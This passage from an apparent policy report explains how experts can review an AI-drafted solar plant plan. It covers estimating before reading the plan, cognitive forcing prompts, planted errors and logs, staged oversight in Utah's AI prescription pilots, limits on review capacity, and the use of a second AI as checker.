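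Both studies compare people within one field. An excellent grid engineer reviewing a loan agreement is probably closer to the inexperienced readers. This is a good reason to have separate reviewers for engineering, finance and local conditions.

Splitting the plan also has a drawback, because only one person reads each claim. Two people should separately check the few claims that could make the plant fail, such as the capacity of the substation. Reviewers can also miss errors that involve more than one subject. If the engineer finds that the grid connection will be six months late but the economist works from the original schedule, the economist will count $2.6 million in sales that the plant won't make. One person should therefore pass each reviewer's changes to the others.

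### Estimating before reading the plan

Reviewers who write down their own figure before seeing the AI's can't anchor on it. *Bias by Necessity* (2026) reports a preregistered experiment in which people saw an irrelevant or misleading figure either before or after the background information for an estimate. On average, the estimates of those who saw the figure first were 51% of the way from it to the true value, compared with 68% for those who saw it afterwards. The paper gives the effect size as 0.52 standard deviations, but its own averages and spreads imply about 0.8.

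If the same percentages applied to a plan that used a 6% discount rate when the evidence supported 8.5%, a reviewer who saw the plan first would settle on about 7.3%. The solar plant's NPV would then be slightly above zero. A reviewer who read the evidence first would settle on about 7.7%, and the NPV would be −$1.2 million.

People who commit to an answer before seeing the AI's recommendation can still learn from it. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025) describes simulated medical emergencies in which participants decided whether a patient needed a blood transfusion. When the AI's recommendation was correct, participants corrected 15 wrong answers after seeing it. When it was incorrect, they changed only two answers from right to wrong, while 26 had been wrong before it appeared. Several participants said that disagreeing with the AI made them reflect on their decision. But participants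 chose when to answer, so those who answered early may have been more confident to begin with.

Before reading the solar plan, the engineer would estimate the plant's output and opening date from the original documents, and the economist would estimate the cost and the discount rate, each with a range. If a figure in the plan falls outside the reviewer's range, both the figure and the estimate need to be backed by evidence. The plan may still be right, since reviewers can cling to a bad estimate.

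### Prompts that make reviewers think

Asking for an estimate first is a form of cognitive forcing, which means interrupting people so that they have to think before they accept an answer. In the best-known test, which Buçinca and colleagues carried out in 2021, forcing reduced over-reliance more than ordinary explanations did, but people tended to dislike the versions that worked best (recounted in Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026, *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*).

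Later results are mixed. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment with 373 participants in which three kinds of cognitive forcing failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations about psychiatric patients' risk of violence. They failed especially with people who don't much enjoy thinking hard.

Ghosh and colleagues ran the test closest to plan review. They gave 214 people five writing tasks, each with an AI-generated plan of the steps and a draft based on it. Three of the plans contained a planted error. One group had to identify the assumptions behind the plan's steps. Another had to pick the most critical step and consider what would happen if it changed or failed. A third group did both, and a fourth got no prompt.

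People who looked for assumptions accepted faulty plans least often, and people who got the "what if" question accepted them most often. The difference between these two groups was statistically significant, but neither differed significantly from the group without a prompt. The abstract's statement that the assumptions prompt "most effectively reduced overreliance" is therefore stronger than this comparison supports.

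A second analysis, adjusted for differences between participants and tasks, seems to show the opposite. The odds of a correct judgement were less than half as high with the assumptions prompt as with no prompt. It also shows people doing better on the faulty plans, while the raw results show them doing worse. Both reversals would make sense if the analysis had accidentally counted wrong answers as right, in which case the prompt did help. Until somebody checks this, the experiment is weak evidence for or against the prompt.

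Interviews with 12 other participants show more clearly how such prompts could help. Seven opened the source material only after the AI had produced its plan, and the prompts often led people to return to it. One participant then noticed that the plan assumed access to information nobody had supplied. In the province, asking "What does this schedule assume about the permit office?" is likely to be more useful than asking "Are you sure?", because it gives the reviewer something to look up.

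### Planted errors and a log

An office can find out what its reviewers catch by planting errors in a plan, as Dratsch and Ghosh did in their experiments. A colleague changes some claims in a copy, keeps a list of the changes, and corrects them before anyone signs. The planted errors should resemble real ones, because reviewers who catch misspelled names may still miss errors of substance. They should also include omissions, such as a missing budget for new inverters.

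The results also help to estimate how many real errors remain. If a reviewer finds eight of ten planted errors and four real ones, the plan probably contained about 4/0.8 = 5 real errors, so about one remains. This estimate works only if the planted errors are about as hard to find as the real ones. Ten planted errors are also too few to judge a reviewer, because a score of eight could reflect a true detection rate anywhere from about 44% to 97%. A score of 40 out of 50 narrows the range to about 66% to 90%, so the office should combine results from several plans.

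Expert review also needs a log of what reviewers changed and why. An entry for the solar plan might read: "Output: plan 20%, engineer's prior estimate 17%, final figure 16%, based on site measurements from 2025; fog explains the difference from the map." The log should also include names, dates and system versions, as the record of resolved data conflicts does.

The log can show whether changes improve a plan. When Mohsenzadegan and colleagues let fixed rules override their model's decisions, the rules changed 401 of 600. They corrected 181 wrong decisions, made 137 right ones wrong, and replaced 83 wrong answers with other wrong answers. The total score rose by 7.3 percentage points, but that net gain doesn't show how many right decisions were lost. Human reviewers can also make a plan worse, and an office that keeps only the final version can't tell when they have.

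### The power to reject a plan

Experts have little power over a decision if they see it only after somebody else has made it. On 6 January 2026, Utah agreed to let an AI system from the company Doctronic renew prescriptions. In a letter of 20 April, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) wrote that it had learned of the agreement only afterwards. The board could still object, but it had missed the chance to shape the terms.

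The same would happen in the province if the engineer received the solar plan a week after the governor had announced the plant. Review has to come before the announcement and before any order or contract that would be expensive to cancel. Checking forty claims at ten minutes each takes less than seven hours, but the grid company may need three weeks to answer a question about one of them, so the schedule has to allow for that.

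Reviewers should also be able to reject a plan by giving a reason, without having to fix it, because people accept more errors when rejecting a plan means extra work. The energy office that wants the plant should fix the plan, and it shouldn't control the reviewers' careers. A minister who overrules a reviewer should record the reasons in the log.

Some documents need less procedure than this. The National Academies advise governments to match the formality of their AI rules to the impact of the system, with lighter guidelines for low-risk tools. A meeting summary needs one reviewer, while a proposal for a $50 million plant needs several with the power to reject it.

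### Oversight that loosens with experience

Utah's newer pilots reduce human review in stages. In October 2026 the state authorised a system from Nolla Health to issue first prescriptions for acne (ABC News, *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'*, 2026). The system can choose only from a short list of skin treatments. According to Bruce (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, a physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions after they are made until the 500th patient, then checks a weekly sample. *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (ASCO AI in Oncology, 2026) reports that Utah added two other pilots at about the same time, one for prescription refills and one for pelvic floor therapy plans.

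The Doctronic pilot has a similar design with larger numbers. Stanford FSI's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* describes real-time review for the first 250 patients and retrospective review for the next 1,000, with complex cases going to a clinician. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the pilot was still in its first stage when the results from its first five months came out. The system had generally agreed with physicians, but the sample was small and the physicians worked for Doctronic. The state has started an independent review.

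The consumer group Public Citizen (2026) objects that such designs make human review "episodic rather than continuous". This is true, but continuous review isn't automatically safer, because people who rarely find an error check less carefully. It matters more whether the early stages provide enough evidence to justify the later ones.

If physicians find no errors in 100 cases, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3%, at 95% confidence. After 500 cases with no errors found, the upper limit falls to 0.6%. These limits assume that physicians catch every error. If they caught only a third, as in Biro and colleagues' experiment with patient messages, the true error rate could be as high as about 9% even when they found no errors in 100 cases. An office should therefore measure what share of planted errors its reviewers catch before it loosens review on the basis of a clean record.

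This approach works poorly for large plans, mainly because there are too few of them and their results take too long to appear. A province that approves five power projects a year would need 20 years to reach its hundredth. Acne usually responds to treatment within months, while a solar plant approved in 2027 might open in 2029 and have its first full year of output in 2030. By then the office will have replaced the AI system several times, so the record will be of a system it no longer uses. The projects also differ from each other much more than acne prescriptions do, and one mistake can cost $50 million.

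Some parts of a plan produce results quickly and often. An office can compare hundreds of extracted figures with their sources within a month, and forecasts of permit dates with the actual dates within a year. Where the AI system has a good record on a task, the office could check only a weekly sample, returning to full checks whenever the system or the type of project changes. It could also use samples for hundreds of similar rooftop installations, but it should still fully review the decision to build a particular large plant.

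### When AI drafts faster than people can read

Software teams already have more AI output than they can review. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a company that had set out to double its output with AI. The study counted pull requests, which are proposed code changes that a colleague normally reads before the team accepts them.

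| | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests | 1 | 3.1 times as many |
| People reviewing them | 1 | 1.5 times as many |
| Share with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Share with a written human comment | 39% | 21% |
| Share with an automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

The median reviewer kept commenting on about three pull requests a month, but approved about twice as many without comment as before. Reviewers seem to have had a fairly fixed capacity for careful review, and they didn't carefully review most of the additional work.

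The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise, which is good evidence against a sudden drop in quality. But He and colleagues note that this measure misses many defects and later maintenance problems. A province also can't undo a power plant the way a software team can often undo a bad change, in minutes.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found that review was scarcest where people used AI most heavily. In open-source AI projects on GitHub, a code-sharing site, people other than the author formally reviewed about 80% of the changes that showed no sign of AI, but fewer than 30% of those from contributors running fleets of AI agents. The rate for the same kind of contributor had been only about 50% in early 2024, so AI explains at most part of the gap.

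*Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) describes tired reviewers who skim or skip reviews, and a debate between developers who want people involved at every step and those who see them as the bottleneck. One company, StrongDM, instructs its agents that people must not review the code.

He and colleagues recommend planning review capacity as carefully as output. Companies should set targets for how much people review and how deeply, decide in advance which output may pass without human review, and track what nobody has read. A planning office could also limit how many plans it accepts. If a careful review takes 60 hours and the reviewers have 130 hours a month, they can handle two plans a month. If an LLM produces ten a month, the backlog would grow by eight each month and reach 48 after half a year, and someone would probably soon suggest approving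 plans without reading them.

Reviewers can save a lot of time by first asking the quickest question that could rule out a plan. Half-hour calls to the grid company about each of ten plans take five hours and might rule out six. Spending an hour checking land ownership for each of the other four might rule out two more. The last two then get a full review of 60 hours each, which brings the total to 129 hours. At $100 an hour, each full review costs $6,000, about 0.01% of the price of the solar plant, so the main constraint is the shortage of qualified people.

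### Can a second AI do the first check?

A second AI can check all 200 claims in a plan, which no reviewer could do in four hours. It can open every reference, repeat the arithmetic, compare units and dates, and list the claims without a source. This is probably the best use of AI in review, and it frees people from checking a random sample of these details.

Breast screening, where two readers usually examine each mammogram, suggests some limits to using AI as a reviewer. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, final accuracy was 80.8% when an AI was the first reader and 85.0% when a person was. The AI found as many cancers but raised more false alarms. The second readers were better at overturning a wrong opinion from the AI than one from a colleague, with about twice the odds of a correct final decision. In a trial cited by the study, replacing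 the second radiologist with AI halved the number of independent readings and preserved the detection rate, but 38% more cases needed a further decision. A planning office should expect its AI checker to create some work as well as save it.

The more serious problem is that two AI systems may have the same blind spots. Suppose the checker catches 80% of errors. If its mistakes are unrelated to the drafter's, it leaves 1.2 of the six errors on average. But if three of the errors come from sources that both systems rely on, such as the land register, the checker will miss all three and an average of 0.6 of the others, leaving 3.6. A third AI with the same blind spot would reduce the average only to about 3.1. All three systems would then report that the site is vacant, and the reviewer would have more confidence in a false claim.

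Using models from different companies helps with errors that come from the models themselves. In *What Should I Do?*, Choudhuri, Moussaoui and colleagues (2026) had models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google sort developers' survey answers, to reduce the risk that one model family's failures would dominate. A label counted if at least two models chose it. The models agreed very closely, but the researchers still labelled about 10% of the answers themselves as a check. An outside check like this is needed because models that agree can still be wrong.

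For the solar plan, the checker should come from a different developer than the drafting model and work from the original documents, without the drafting model's explanations. The office should also test the checker with planted errors, including some that appear in every document. Human reviewers can then concentrate on what neither system can observe, such as the goats and the actual transformer. Reviewers should get the checker's findings only after recording their own estimates, and a clean result from the checker should never count as one of the required signatures.

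Choudhuri and colleagues found that the developers they surveyed wanted a similar division, delegating work they could verify and keeping judgement and accountability for themselves.

### Who does what for the solar plant

Each signature in the table covers only the task in its row. For example, the economist who signs for the DSCR is not vouching for the substation.

| Task | Who does it | What evidence is needed | Who signs |
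|---|---|---|---|
| Check references, arithmetic, units and dates | A second AI for all claims; a planner for those that drive the decision | The exact page behind each claim | The planner |
| Estimate the output | A solar engineer, before reading the plan | Site measurements, the regional map and weather records | The solar engineer |
| Confirm the grid connection | A grid engineer, with a second engineer checking separately | An inspection of the substation, a connection study and a list of capacity already promised | The grid company, in a connection agreement |
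| Design the substation | A licensed engineer who directs the work | Calculations, ground surveys and equipment data | The licensed engineer, with a seal |
| Estimate cost and schedule | A cost engineer | Suppliers' quotations, recent permit times and results from similar projects | The cost engineer |
| Test the NPV and DSCR | An economist, using the engineers' corrected figures | Written loan offers, the sales contract and the utility's payment record | The economist |
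| Find out who uses the site | A district official, with the herders | A visit in spring and a record that the families have confirmed | The district official |
| Estimate the flood risk | A hydrologist, with older residents | Drainage surveys, flood records and residents' accounts | The hydrologist |
| Decide whether the flood risk and the loss of pasture are acceptable | The provincial assembly, after hearing those affected | The estimates with their ranges, and the cost of the alternatives | The assembly, by a recorded vote |
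| Guarantee the loan | The treasury | The debt law, existing guarantees and the possible loss | The minister with the legal power to give the guarantee |
| Commit the province's money and land | The cabinet | All the signatures above, the review log and any unresolved objections | The official whom the law authorises to sign |
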